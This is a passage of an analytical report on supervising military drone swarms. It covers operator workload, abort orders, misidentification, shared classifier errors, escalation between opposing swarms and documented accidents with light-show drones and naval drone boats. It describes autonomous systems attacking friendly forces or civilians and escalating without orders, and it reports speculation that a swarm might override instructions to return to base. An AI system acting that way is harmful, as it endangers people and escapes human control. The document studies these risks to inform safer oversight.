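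The beacon results suggest why sensible orders can backfire. Each beacon instruction changed the behaviour of about 30 robots, compared with 10 for each selection, and operators whose instructions affected more robots tended to score lower. A beacon also keeps working until someone removes it, so it can affect robots that arrive later and were never meant to receive the order. Kolling and colleagues conjecture that mistakes with beacons therefore last longer, but they did not test this separately.

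Larger swarms were harder to steer by either method. When swarms grew from 50 to 200 robots, scores fell by about 120 points with selection and 220 with beacons, while the autonomous programs did about as well at every size. The larger drop with beacons conflicts with the review mentioned earlier, in which beacons caught up as swarms grew. But a broader statistical test in the same experiment showed no significant interaction between method and size, so the experiment doesn't establish which method suits large swarms.

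### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The best evidence from real vehicles comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. At its final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one person in a virtual-reality headset supervised a mixed swarm of small aircraft and ground robots searching a mock town. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

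On the main days of data collection, the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles, and simulated ones brought the total above 100. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used these to estimate workload every five seconds. About 3% of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) were above the overload threshold. The longest period of continuous overload on the most stressful day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds.

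The peaks came while distinguished visitors were watching and the plan was to launch all 91 real vehicles at once. Many blocked one another's routes. The fleet was large for its launch area, and *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) uses simulation to study how to get so many vehicles out of it. The commander would normally have waited for the vehicles to clear the blockages themselves but, with an audience, began issuing orders earlier. Later orders to larger groups caused more blockages. During the visit, 16% of the estimates showed overload.

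This looks like neglect benevolence outside the laboratory, but nobody repeated the launch with a more patient commander. The number of vehicles would have caused some of the extra blockages under any commander.

The commander's highest workload and longest overload of the day both came while trying to understand what the swarm was doing, before deciding what orders to give it. The workload was highest when the commander was working out which aircraft were still blocked and why others were coming back. Aircraft returned to the launch area both when they had finished their task and when a simulated enemy had disabled them, so the movement alone didn't show whether an aircraft had succeeded or been lost. The longest overload came after the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to establish how many vehicles were still active, how many the enemy had disabled and how many needed new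 batteries.

The 3% figure needs some caution because it comes from only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with an average from a model of another task. This is a serious gap because the job is largely watching a display. Workload is also a poor measure of whether the commander's orders were right.

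The commander also had help from people who watched for hazards, changed batteries and relayed radio messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, whose swarm commander did not command the swarm directly. That team divided the human work into five roles, including an operator who turned the mission plan into swarm tactics and an engineer who monitored the network and the health of individual vehicles.

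### How far playbooks and displays help

In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams argued for playbooks and good displays. She compared the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a prepared play and adjusts it to the weather and the defence. Workload rose while the commander adjusted a play and fell once the play was under way. Starting a complete mission plan hardly changed workload. The display used compact symbols for each vehicle's battery, task and radio contact, and left out information the commander didn't need.

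This is a good way to give orders to a hundred vehicles. Software chose suitable vehicles and planned their routes, so the commander could think about the mission. It also removed some of the unpredictability discussed above, because a central dispatcher assigned the work and the group's main actions did not have to emerge from local reactions.

A prepared menu of plays works less well when the situation departs from what the designers expected. The OFFSET team prepared its plays for each exercise, rehearsed in simulation and revised its plans between shifts, but the simulated enemy still disabled vehicles faster than the plans could easily handle. The team responded by sending a person through the launch area with a device that revived the disabled vehicles, which no commander could do in combat.

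The foraging experiment shows the same weakness. The program in which robots wandered and stopped at finds collected 68% on open ground but only 30% among rooms and corridors. People using selection fell much less, from 49% to 35%. The program in which robots repelled one another beat the people using selection on both maps, so a better play can outperform human improvisation. But someone has to have written that play beforehand, and the operator has to recognise that it is the one to use.

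Unexpected situations also give the operator more work at an awkward time. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) reports an experiment in which operators' heart rate and skin conductance rose when resources were unavailable and they had to send robots to find alternatives. Both stayed fairly steady when a task could start immediately. Operators whose average workload is low may therefore still be strained in the few minutes when a plan fails.

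Better displays could help with those minutes. The predictive display in the 2012 experiment recovered most of the targets lost to delay, but it projected slow robots forward in straight lines, which would be much less reliable for fast drones reacting to one another. A display could also show which drones have received an order and whether the swarm is still settling. The 2018 survey suggests estimating whether it has settled from the time since the last command, the swarm's cohesion and how closely it follows the intended direction. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) argues that human control is meaningful only if operators can see enough, understand how uncertain the information is and override the system.

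### Why an abort order can arrive late or only in part

Waiting for a swarm to settle is a mistake when it is heading for the wrong place. The operator has to judge whether the swarm is going wrong or only looks disorderly on its way to the right result, and an operator who has experienced neglect benevolence could take longer to decide.

Delay affects both the operator's view of a mistake and the command to correct it. With a delay of 10 seconds in each direction, as in the 2012 experiment, an operator who reacted instantly would stop a drone 20 seconds after its mistake. At 20 m/s, the drone would have flown 400 m by then. A good radio link is much faster, but jamming and the operator's own thinking time can add back the time it saves.

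Some drones may not receive the order. If each of 50 drones has a 95% chance of receiving an abort, independently of the others, the chance that all of them receive it is only about 8%, and on average two or three will fly on. Sending the abort three times raises the chance that every drone receives it to over 99%. Repetition is usually harmless here, because a second "stop" doesn't restart a negotiation between drones, as a second "join together" can.

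Missed messages are rarely independent. The OFFSET vehicles needed a line of sight to their base station and sometimes lost contact as they moved around the town, so a drone behind a building could miss all three attempts. In the foraging simulation, robots that lost their link to the base disappeared from the operator's screen and kept wandering. An operator with a display like that might see every visible drone obey and conclude that the abort had worked.

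An abort that stops only some of the drones can create new problems. The stopped drones are in the path of the others, and if they still broadcast their speed, they slow their neighbours much as a partly failed drone does. In the valley, if "abort" only sends the drones back to searching, one that missed the order will keep circling the lorry and may draw the others back to it.

Recalling the whole swarm at once could cause collisions by sending all the aircraft through the same airspace. The OFFSET planners kept groups in separate regions partly to avoid mid-air collisions on the way to and from the launch area. An order to stop in place avoids this crowding, but fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover. Unless the drones have automatic limits of their own, a commander may have to choose between risking collisions and giving an order that some aircraft cannot follow.

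## How could a swarm attack its own side or civilians?

An unintended engagement is an attack on a person or object that the commander did not mean to attack. If the victims belong to the commander's own or allied forces, it is fratricide. A swarm could cause an unintended engagement because its drones misidentify what they see, use a wrong position or old information, or keep operating beyond the place and time the commander intended. A single autonomous weapon can fail in most of these ways too, but drones in a swarm also influence one another, so one drone's mistake can spread to the group. There is little evidence from swarms themselves, so the case for concern rests mostly on reasoning and on accidents with other machines.

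### Routes to the wrong target

Suppose the twelve drones searching the valley for a missile launcher carry small warheads, and a friendly supply lorry drives in from the south.

The drones may mistake the lorry for the launcher, as any autonomous weapon might. *Swords and Shields*, an article on how autonomy affects attack and defence, gives the example of a weapon that recognises a tank on a sunny day but may not recognise it in fog or snow, or when a tree hides part of it. A high confidence score from the software is poor protection against such mistakes. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes an experiment in which image-recognition software labelled pictures that looked like static to people as animals or objects, with more than 99.6% confidence.

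A drone can also recognise the launcher correctly but report the wrong location for it. A camera pointing 3 degrees off misplaces an object 1 km away by about 52 m, and an error in the drone's own position adds to that. A lone drone that keeps the target in view can correct the error as it approaches. In a swarm, one drone may find the target and another attack it. If the attacker flies to the reported coordinates without using its own camera to find the target, the error goes uncorrected.

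The drones' map of friendly forces may be out of date. For example, they might be programmed not to attack within 500 m of any friendly unit's last known position. If the position they hold for a friendly lorry is a minute old and the lorry is travelling at 15 m/s, it is now 900 m away, outside the protected area. This could happen with any weapon that relies on such a map, but drones in a swarm may also hold different versions of the map because some missed the last update. If they assign the attack by an auction based only on battery charge, the drone with the oldest map may win and carry out the attack.

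One drone's false detection can spread to others in the swarm. If drone 7 mistakes the lorry for the launcher, its circling can draw in its neighbours, as with the burnt-out lorry. This matters even if the swarm is unarmed because, as Verbruggen points out, a swarm used only for surveillance can supply the information behind a deadly attack. An enemy might also plant the false detection. Imani and Lan, in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that safe group behaviour depends on the integrity of each drone's local information and of the links through which the drones coordinate.

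Finally, drones may operate outside the permitted area or time. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), by the United Nations disarmament institute UNIDIR, counts harm at an unintended time or place as an accident and lists changed circumstances after launch as one possible cause. A lone weapon with a faulty clock could attack after a ceasefire begins. In a swarm, even a drone with a working clock and an accurate map may cross a boundary because it is following or avoiding its neighbours.

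### When all the drones agree

Letting the drones vote before they attack can guard against misidentification, but it helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes at the same time.

Suppose twenty drones look at the same friendly vehicle, and each has a 2% chance of identifying it as hostile. If the errors are independent and one detection is enough to trigger an attack, the chance of an attack is

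1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

If at least eleven drones must agree, the chance falls to about 3 in 100 trillion.

Now suppose all twenty drones run the same faulty classifier, the software that identifies objects, and they all make the same errors at the same time. The chance of an attack is then 2% under either rule, because a vote can't correct an error that every drone makes.

Real drones would probably make some errors together and others independently. The middle column below is based on an assumed 1% chance that something fools every drone at once and, if nothing does, a separate 1% chance of error for each drone.

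| Detections needed for an attack | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 33% | 19% | 2% |
| 2 of 20 | 6% | 2.7% | 2% |
| 11 of 20 | Almost 0 | 1% | 2% |

The vote removes almost all the risk from separate errors but none of the risk from shared ones. Raising the threshold from eleven votes to fifteen would make no practical difference to the middle column. To get below 1%, a designer would have to make the drones less alike, for example by giving some of them a heat camera or different recognition software. That would make the swarm more expensive and harder to maintain.

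The first row shows that, surprisingly, shared errors make an attack less likely when one detection is enough, because the swarm has only one chance to be wrong instead of the twenty it would have if each of its twenty drones made separate errors. But a shared error may send all twenty drones after the same vehicle.

Recognition software may misidentify every vehicle of the same kind. A 2% error rate could mean that the software occasionally fails on any vehicle, or that it always fails on the 2% of vehicles with a certain type of trailer. In the second case, software that had scored 98% in testing would misidentify all ten lorries in a convoy where each had that trailer.

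Drones can also turn separate errors into shared ones by talking to one another. Suppose their software flags 90% of hostile vehicles and 2% of all others, and one vehicle in a hundred in the area is hostile. After n independent detections, the odds that a vehicle is hostile are

(1/99) × 45ⁿ

where 45 is 90% divided by 2%. One detection gives a probability of about 31%, and two give 95%. Drone 7 flags the lorry, and drone 8, which has a poor view, passes the report on as its own. If drone 9 counts these as two detections, its estimate rises from 31% to 95% although no other drone has identified the lorry. Labelling each report with the drone that made the original observation would prevent this. A rule such as "turn towards a circling neighbour" carries no such label, so a drone can misread five circling neighbours just as an operator can.

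### How much damage before someone can intervene?

Scharre focuses more on the consequences of a failure than on its likelihood. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do from when it starts failing until a person can correct it. This depends on the type of weapon and target, how long someone takes to intervene, how quickly the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it has and how far it can travel.

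He compares four weapons, two existing and two hypothetical, that could all use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars.

- HARM, a homing missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar. If its software mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one, the friendly radar has to be in the missile's narrow field of view during that short time.
- Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It can still hit only one target, but has far more opportunity to find a wrong one.
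- A reusable drone that asks for approval before each attack could search just as widely. Once the operator noticed an error, the operator could refuse further attacks.
- A reusable drone that attacks without asking could go on hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

Scharre's comparison does not include a swarm, but it can be extended to one. Twenty single-use drones that choose their own targets can make as many attacks as one drone with twenty missiles, and can make them at the same time in different places. The number of wrong attacks is roughly the attack rate multiplied by the time until someone stops the swarm, up to the number of weapons available. If a failing swarm attacks one vehicle every 10 seconds and the operator takes 90 seconds to notice the problem and stop the drones, it attacks nine vehicles, but if all twenty drones attack at once, the operator has no time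 to stop any of them.

Identical weapons also share their faults. Scharre reports that eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they first crossed the international date line, because of a fault that testing had missed. This was a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables or misleads many vehicles at once. Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all make the same mistake in the same way, but identical weapons could. His worst case is therefore mass fratricide, in which a whole fleet attacks its own side.

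He also warns that even a low error rate can lead to many attacks on friendly forces. A 1 in 10,000 chance of fratricide per encounter would produce about 200 attacks over two million encounters between the weapon and friendly forces. A large air campaign could realistically involve that many encounters, though a small swarm on a short mission would have far fewer.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

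Scharre bases his pessimism on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot observe. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part quickly affects the next, leaving little time to respond.

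His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut down two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid its indicator light. Then a pressure valve stuck open, and its warning light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Each fault was minor, and the operators made some wrong decisions because their instruments gave misleading readings.

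A swarm under emergent control seems to fit the theory. Its drones affect one another through reactions that the operator cannot see directly, and a wrong detection can spread within seconds. Designers can loosen the coupling by making drones wait, check again or request confirmation before they attack, but the swarm then loses some of the speed that armies want from it.

High reliability theorists are more optimistic. They argue that well-run organisations can operate dangerous technology very safely if they make safety their priority, train constantly and learn from small errors. The US Navy's submarine safety record supports this view. Scharre reports that the navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme for design, materials and testing, and by 2003 it had not lost a submarine certified under it.

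Scharre doubts that every armed force could apply such standards to autonomous weapons. UNIDIR raises the more basic problem that a culture of reliability among operators may not be enough when a system works mostly out of their sight. It also argues that backup systems can cause accidents, because they add interactions and encourage people to take more risks. Voting in a swarm could have this effect if operators check targets less carefully because the drones have already agreed.

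Normal accident theory predicts that an accident will happen eventually, but not when or how often, and Scharre accepts that nobody may be able to estimate the rate accurately. Commanders need to know whether a swarm would cause more wrong attacks than the artillery or piloted aircraft that might do the same job, and they cannot learn this from the theory. The theory is still a good reason to limit the damage from failures instead of relying on preventing all of them.

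### Limits and human approval

Scharre largely accepts that tight limits and human approval can contain the damage. If the drones are allowed to search only one square kilometre for ten minutes, they have few opportunities to find a wrong target. If an operator must approve each attack, the first mistaken attack may still go ahead, but the operator can refuse the next. Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker in a financial market, which halts trading before one fall in prices causes another.

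His example is the American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at military bases. Its software tracks incoming rounds and automatically marks the airspace around friendly aircraft as off-limits. A person then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Although the software is better at tracking, the person can respond to situations its designers did not foresee.

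Approval helps only if the operator can judge the target independently. US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the first after an operator accepted the system's wrong identification. Verbruggen warns that operators may approve a machine's recommendation without examining it critically. A swarm could make this worse, since an operator who sees that twenty drones have identified a vehicle as hostile may treat this as twenty independent identifications when all the drones use the same classifier. Showing the operator the original image would help more than showing how many drones agree.

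The reply also depends on the operator approving each target and having time to do so. Approving a search area and a list of target types would be quicker, but would leave the choice of individual vehicles to the drones. If fifty drones attacked an air defence site, approving each target might take too long unless someone had chosen the targets before launch. If the drones are allowed to keep attacking after they lose their radio link, which Scharre calls a "fail-deadly" design, jamming prevents the operator from approving or rejecting targets.

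The live-fire demonstrations described earlier avoided most of these difficulties because one operator assigned a few targets in an area the military controlled. Scharre's concerns apply much more to a large swarm that chooses its own targets.

### When two swarms meet

An army can test its swarm against an imitation of the enemy's swarm but not against the real one, because the enemy keeps its software secret. Two swarms can therefore each pass their tests and still behave dangerously when they interact.

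In an invented example, swarms A and B patrol opposite sides of a border, and each sends more drones to a sector when the other does. A sends 1.5 drones for each B drone it detects, and B sends 0.8 for each A drone. Their owners tested each swarm separately against a mock enemy. A's mock enemy sent 0.5 drones for each of A's, so each full exchange multiplied the numbers by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the confrontation faded. B's mock enemy sent one drone for each of B's, so the multiplier was 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and the numbers fell there too.

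When the real swarms meet, the multiplier is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. If A starts with five drones in the sector, after ten exchanges it has about 31 and B has about 25. At three seconds per exchange, this takes half a minute. Neither swarm has malfunctioned, and neither owner has seen this behaviour in a test. If either swarm also has a rule to fire when it is outnumbered or crowded, it may start shooting without anyone ordering it to.

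In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) describe a similar danger in a political crisis. Opposing swarms deployed close together would have to react to signs of an attack in a split second, possibly by striking back before they were destroyed. Sunlight that a sensor mistook for a rocket flame, or a sudden movement by the other side, could start a fight.

The evidence that opposing swarms could react to each other in harmful ways comes from commerce. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one seller eventually intervened. Automated trading also contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices fell sharply within minutes. Exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but two armies at war have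 no outside authority that can stop both swarms.

The comparison is limited because a seller can change a price endlessly at almost no cost, while drones run out of battery charge and ammunition and take time to move. Two swarms fighting over open sea may harm nobody, but the danger to people grows if they fight over a town, or if one swarm follows the other across its own side's positions. Allied swarms could cause similar problems if their owners never tested them together, though allies can share their software or agree to keep their drones apart.

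More dramatic predictions have weaker support. Klare, in *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?*, suggests that a swarm might on its own initiative attack friendly forces, destroy civilian infrastructure or override its instructions to return to base. He presents this as speculation and describes no swarm that has done so. He also cites a more cautious 2021 warning from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which listed untested interactions between autonomous weapons among the possible causes of unintended escalation. The border example requires only two simple rules, not the "group-mind" that Klare imagines.

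### Why civilians are harder to protect

Friendly forces can help a swarm avoid them by reporting their positions, staying out of its search area and carrying identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. Aircraft, for example, use this equipment to identify themselves to their own side's radars.

Civilians have no IFF and usually don't know where the search area is. A lorry that sends no friendly signal might belong to the enemy or to a farmer. A swarm that treated every vehicle without a friendly signal as hostile could protect its own side quite well while attacking civilians, so the drones need positive evidence that a target is military.

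Civilians may also greatly outnumber enemy forces, in which case even a good classifier can flag more civilians than enemies. In a town with ten hostile vehicles and 990 civilian ones, software that flags 90% of hostile vehicles and 2% of others would flag nine hostile vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. An operator approving each attack would have to reject about two of every three requests. In a convoy with 90 hostile vehicles and ten civilian ones, the same software would flag 81 hostile vehicles and probably no civilian ones. A test on a range full of military targets therefore reveals little about how the swarm would perform in a town.

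Even if a swarm correctly identifies a lawful target, it can harm civilians nearby. Before launching a HARM, an operator can consider whether a particular radar is next to houses, but Scharre notes that a Harpy's operator can judge only the general risk of attacking radars across the search area. Emergent coordination also makes it harder to predict how many drones will attack. A commander might accept the risk of one small warhead hitting a launcher near a house, but six drones might attack it, and the last might arrive after neighbours have come to help the wounded.

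A drone can hurt people without attacking anything. If it loses power at a height of 100 m while flying at 20 m/s, it hits the ground about 4.5 seconds later and 90 m further on (ignoring air resistance), possibly with a live warhead. A drone that loses its position may travel much further before it comes down. Soldiers can keep away from the area under the planned route, but residents may have nowhere else to go. Larger swarms increase this risk even if each drone is equally reliable. If each drone has a 1% chance of being lost during a mission, a swarm of 100 will lose one per mission on average.

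### Can a swarm be reliable if its drones are unpredictable?

Some unpredictability may be useful. Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense* that emergent behaviour can make individual drones less predictable while making the swarm as a whole more reliable. For example, an enemy will find it harder to defend against drones whose movements it cannot predict. He concludes that critics who object to unpredictable drones and supporters who point to a reliable swarm can both be right, because they are assessing different levels.

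The argument is plausible for completing a mission, although Trusilo offers no measurements. It is less convincing for preventing wrong attacks. Suppose each drone has a 70% chance of destroying its target, a 0.1% chance of hitting something else and otherwise misses harmlessly. If twenty drones attack independently, they are almost certain to destroy the target, but the chance of at least one wrong strike rises to about 2%. Over 50 such missions, that chance reaches about 63%, which would be unacceptable.

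Most of that increase comes from the number of attacks, which coordination could reduce. If the drones attacked one at a time and stopped once they had destroyed the target, they would need only 1.4 attacks on average, and the chance of a wrong strike would be about 0.14% per mission. So a swarm's ability to adapt can make it safer as well as more effective, provided the drones can tell when the target is destroyed and stop the remaining attacks in time.

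Nathan Wood's article *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* focuses on whether a weapon can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, which is more relevant to attacks on friendly forces or civilians than whether the mission succeeds. Wood also argues that simple reliability figures cannot settle whether an armed force should use such a weapon, because the result depends on how the weapon changes the work of the soldiers around it.

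An infantry platoon advancing beneath a swarm needs to know where the drones may attack and when they will stop. The behavior of each drone matters to these soldiers because a high success rate for the swarm as a whole does little to protect them from one drone with the wrong map.

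## What accidents have tests and displays produced?

Accidents in tests and displays have destroyed hundreds of drones, seriously injured a child and thrown a boat captain into the water. No published investigation attributes any of the events below to emergent behaviour. The best-documented accidents happened at civilian light shows, because official bodies such as the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) publish their findings. Most public information about military tests comes from journalists.

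The last column of the table distinguishes "contact", where vehicles collided, from "reaction", where one vehicle's software changed its behaviour because of another vehicle, as it would in a swarm. Vehicles can collide without reacting to one another.

| Date and place | Vehicles | Control | What failed | Harm | Investigation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, Melbourne | 500 show drones | Scripted | Wind above the drones' limit, unnoticed by the crew | 427 drones lost | Official (ATSB), final | Contact, no reaction |
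| December 2024, Orlando | About 500 show drones | Scripted | Flight paths not sent, show rotated | Child seriously injured | Official (NTSB), preliminary | Contact, no sign of reaction |
| January 2025, Germany | One Ghost X | Single aircraft | Rotor | Crash near soldiers | Maker's account only | None |
| May 2025, US Navy exercise | More than a dozen boats | Lattice autonomy software | Boats rejected inputs and idled | Hazard to other vessels | Navy follow-up report, seen by the press | None shown |
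| June 2025, California | One drone boat under tow | Autonomy switched on by mistake | Mistaken command | Support boat capsized | Safety investigation, described in a book | Possible reaction to the crewed towboat |
| July 2025, off California | Two drone boats | Details unpublished | One boat stalled, another hit it | Collision, no reported injuries | None published | Contact, reaction unknown |
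| November 2025, Florida | Two Altius drones, separate tests | Single aircraft | Unpublished | Two crashes | Air Force test summary, seen by the press | None |
| May 2026, Sydney | About 1,000 show drones | Light-show programme | Position accuracy, perhaps through radio interference | 89 drones down | Official (ATSB), pending | Unknown |

### Melbourne: 500 drones in too much wind

On 14 July 2023, a company launched 500 quadcopters for a show over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour and lost 427 of them. In the ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, investigators traced the loss to wind that exceeded the aircraft's limit and to a crew who did not know it. (RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft.)

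Each drone followed its own timed list of waypoints, coming as close as 1.5 m to its neighbours. The drones had no sensors for avoiding each other, so safety depended on every drone being in the right place at the right time. Two neighbours 1.5 m apart would touch if each strayed 0.75 m towards the other, but the "too far" warning on the pilot's screen appeared only when a drone was more than 0.8 m out of place. A steady wind pushing every drone equally would have preserved the gaps, so the collisions presumably came from gusts and from some drones holding position better than others.

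The drones' wind limit was 8 m/s. The crew's last reading before launch, taken at ground level, was about 7.2 m/s. The pilot pointed out that nobody had measured gusts at the height of the show. The copilot, who was also the company's chief pilot, thought the conditions were suitable. A checklist called for readings every five minutes in the last half-hour "if the pilot has capacity", but a recording of the control computer captured only one. The pilot had spent much of that half-hour working out how to move the show clear of a boat's mast, while the client and others interrupted.

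Once the drones were running, the control screen displayed the wind they were encountering. A software update had added this feature, but the crew had no formal training on the update, and neither pilot knew about the feature. The reading appeared in a corner of the screen, and no alarm sounded when it passed the limit. The pilot told investigators that they would probably have ended the show if they had noticed the reading.

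The failure then took about two and a half minutes:

- 18:30:15: The pilot gives the launch command, which starts a 10-second countdown.
- About 18:30:40: The computer shows 45 drones with errors, and another 78 out of position over the next 30 seconds.
- 18:31:11: The group automatically starts moving out over the water. Within 30 seconds, more than half the drones have errors.
- 18:31:43: The pilot orders the drones to hold position but has not selected any drones to receive the order.
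- 18:31:48: The pilot repeats the order, and it reaches every drone still connected.
- 18:32:30 to 18:32:50: The computer loses contact with almost 400 drones.

The pilot had roughly half a minute to stop the show while the drones were still above the launch site, and every option after that was poor. The drones could not hold position on command because the wind over the harbour was more than twice their limit. Recalling them all would probably have caused many collisions. A landing command would have brought them straight down into the water, and some drones with critical errors did land this way automatically. Any drone that left the permitted area would turn back, then shut off its motors if it failed to re-enter.

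These responses are sensible for one drone in trouble, but they worked badly for hundreds at once. Under the emergency procedure for an autopilot failure, the pilot had to bring the affected drone home, by hand if necessary. The pilot had never seen more than one such failure at a time and now had up to ten.

Better collision avoidance might have saved some of the drones early on, but they would still have lacked the power to hold their position in that wind. The company now sends up a single drone before each show to measure the wind in the show area, and has added points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue. The ATSB also recommended an active wind alert. The manufacturer replied that an alert was technically possible and that it was considering adding one.

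### Orlando and Sydney: wrong paths and lost positions

The Orlando drones had faulty instructions. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the crew were preparing 500 drones for a show at Lake Eola on 21 December 2024 when about five would not accept the launch data. The crew worked on the network, restarted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still had problems. Every remaining drone showed green, but nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths, and the show was rotated by 7 degrees.

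The drones rose in uneven layers. As they moved towards their first picture, they changed position and height and began to collide. One drone, weighing about 1 kg, flew at the audience and hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries.

A rotation of 7 degrees moves a point 100 m from the centre by about 12 m. The rotation brought the boundary meant to contain the drones too close to the audience. The crew had also set the boundary at 5 m instead of the company's usual 1 m, which reduced the safety area further. A green light showed the crew that a drone was ready to fly, but not that it had the right path, and a drone that is working properly can still hit someone if its path is wrong.

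After the collisions, the pilot let the show continue. Pausing it would have taken several steps, and the pilot judged that recovering the drones mid-show was riskier than letting them finish. The remaining drones completed their routes and landed safely. The Melbourne pilot had tried to stop the group and lost most of the drones, though the wind makes the two decisions hard to compare. The NTSB's account is preliminary and relies partly on what the pilot and company reported, so the cause is still uncertain.

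On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones came down during a festival show in Sydney. Nobody was hurt. Mejias and Roberts (2026), in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, note that the failure "has been blamed on radio interference". The operator, Skymagic, said some drones had begun "failsafe landing procedures in response to compromised positional accuracy" (LBC, 2026). If so, some of the drones that came down could still fly and were following their emergency instructions.

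Accounts differ on where the 89 drones landed. Skymagic said that all of them landed in the water. Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026) reports that 83 landed in the water and six on a boardwalk, where they could have hit people. A harbour worker described hearing drones smash onto a cement marina. The ATSB has classified the event partly as a data-link problem and expects to finish its investigation in the last quarter of 2026.

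All three shows lost far more drones than independent breakdowns would explain. Melbourne lost 85% of its fleet and Sydney about 9%. Orlando lost about 10%, judging by the number of damaged or missing drones in the NTSB's account. If each drone had a separate 1% chance of failing, a show of 500 would lose about five, and a loss of 40 or more would be extraordinarily unlikely. A shared cause can therefore bring down a large part of a group whose members never communicate. A military swarm could fail in the same way, so investigators would need to rule out a shared cause before attributing the losses to emergent behavior.

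### More than a dozen boats stop at once

In May 2025, several US Navy drone boats failed together during an exercise. They were running Lattice, autonomy software made by the American defence company Anduril. Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when they rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* gives the number idled as more than a dozen.

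A group of boats drifting without power can obstruct other vessels, even if idling is a reasonable default for a single malfunctioning boat. Military personnel worked overnight to tow the boats to shore, finishing at 9 the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

Four sailors took a much harsher view in a routine follow-up report, which the *Journal* saw. They complained of continuous security and safety violations and wrote that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. In strong language for such a report, they warned that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software's configuration. Nobody is reported to have been hurt.

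Anduril confirmed that several boats had to be towed in because of a software fault, and said it fixed the fault before testing resumed. Its published reply, quoted at length in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, argued that large exercises are the right place for such problems to appear because they bring together systems built on different assumptions. The company also wrote "we do fail … a lot", and accused its critics of picking a few bad events out of thousands of tests a year. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that people were looking for ways to knock the company down because it was disrupting an industry.

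Anduril's defence of testing is persuasive, since it is far better to find a fault in an exercise than in a war. But the company's reply, as Chomsky reports it, does not address the sailors' main complaint. They had objected to how the company's representatives advised the military, as well as to the software.

If one software fault did stop all the boats, this was a common-mode failure, and each boat might have idled even if it had been alone. Nothing published suggests that one boat's behaviour caused another to stop.

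### A keep-away rule on a tow line

A month later, another drone boat capsized the vessel towing it. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives the fullest account. Support vessels were towing drone boats out of a Californian marina. The drone boats' engines were in neutral and their autonomy was off, but one of them, running software from the defence contractor L3Harris, suddenly switched into autonomous mode.

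In that mode, the drone boat had to keep at least 80 m from all other objects. It sped away while still tied to the towboat, slowed down, sped up again and began crossing from side to side in front of the towboat. The towboat's captain could not take control of the drone. His boat capsized and threw him into the water, and the drone then turned and sped towards the capsized boat. Another captain put his boat between them while a third boat rescued the man, about three minutes after the drone first moved. He was not seriously injured.

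Safety investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a command that disabled the lock on autonomous mode. The fixes included adding a physical button to the boats to block such commands and a prominent display of their current mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company, and that its software had proved able to control a mix of uncrewed vehicles.

This accident comes closest to the danger described earlier, in which a drone follows a reasonable local rule and still causes harm. Keeping 80 m from everything makes sense in open water, but a boat on a shorter tow line cannot do it. The rule could therefore explain the violent movements at the start. It explains less well why the boat came back towards the vessel it was supposed to avoid. Manson writes that the reasons remain unclear.

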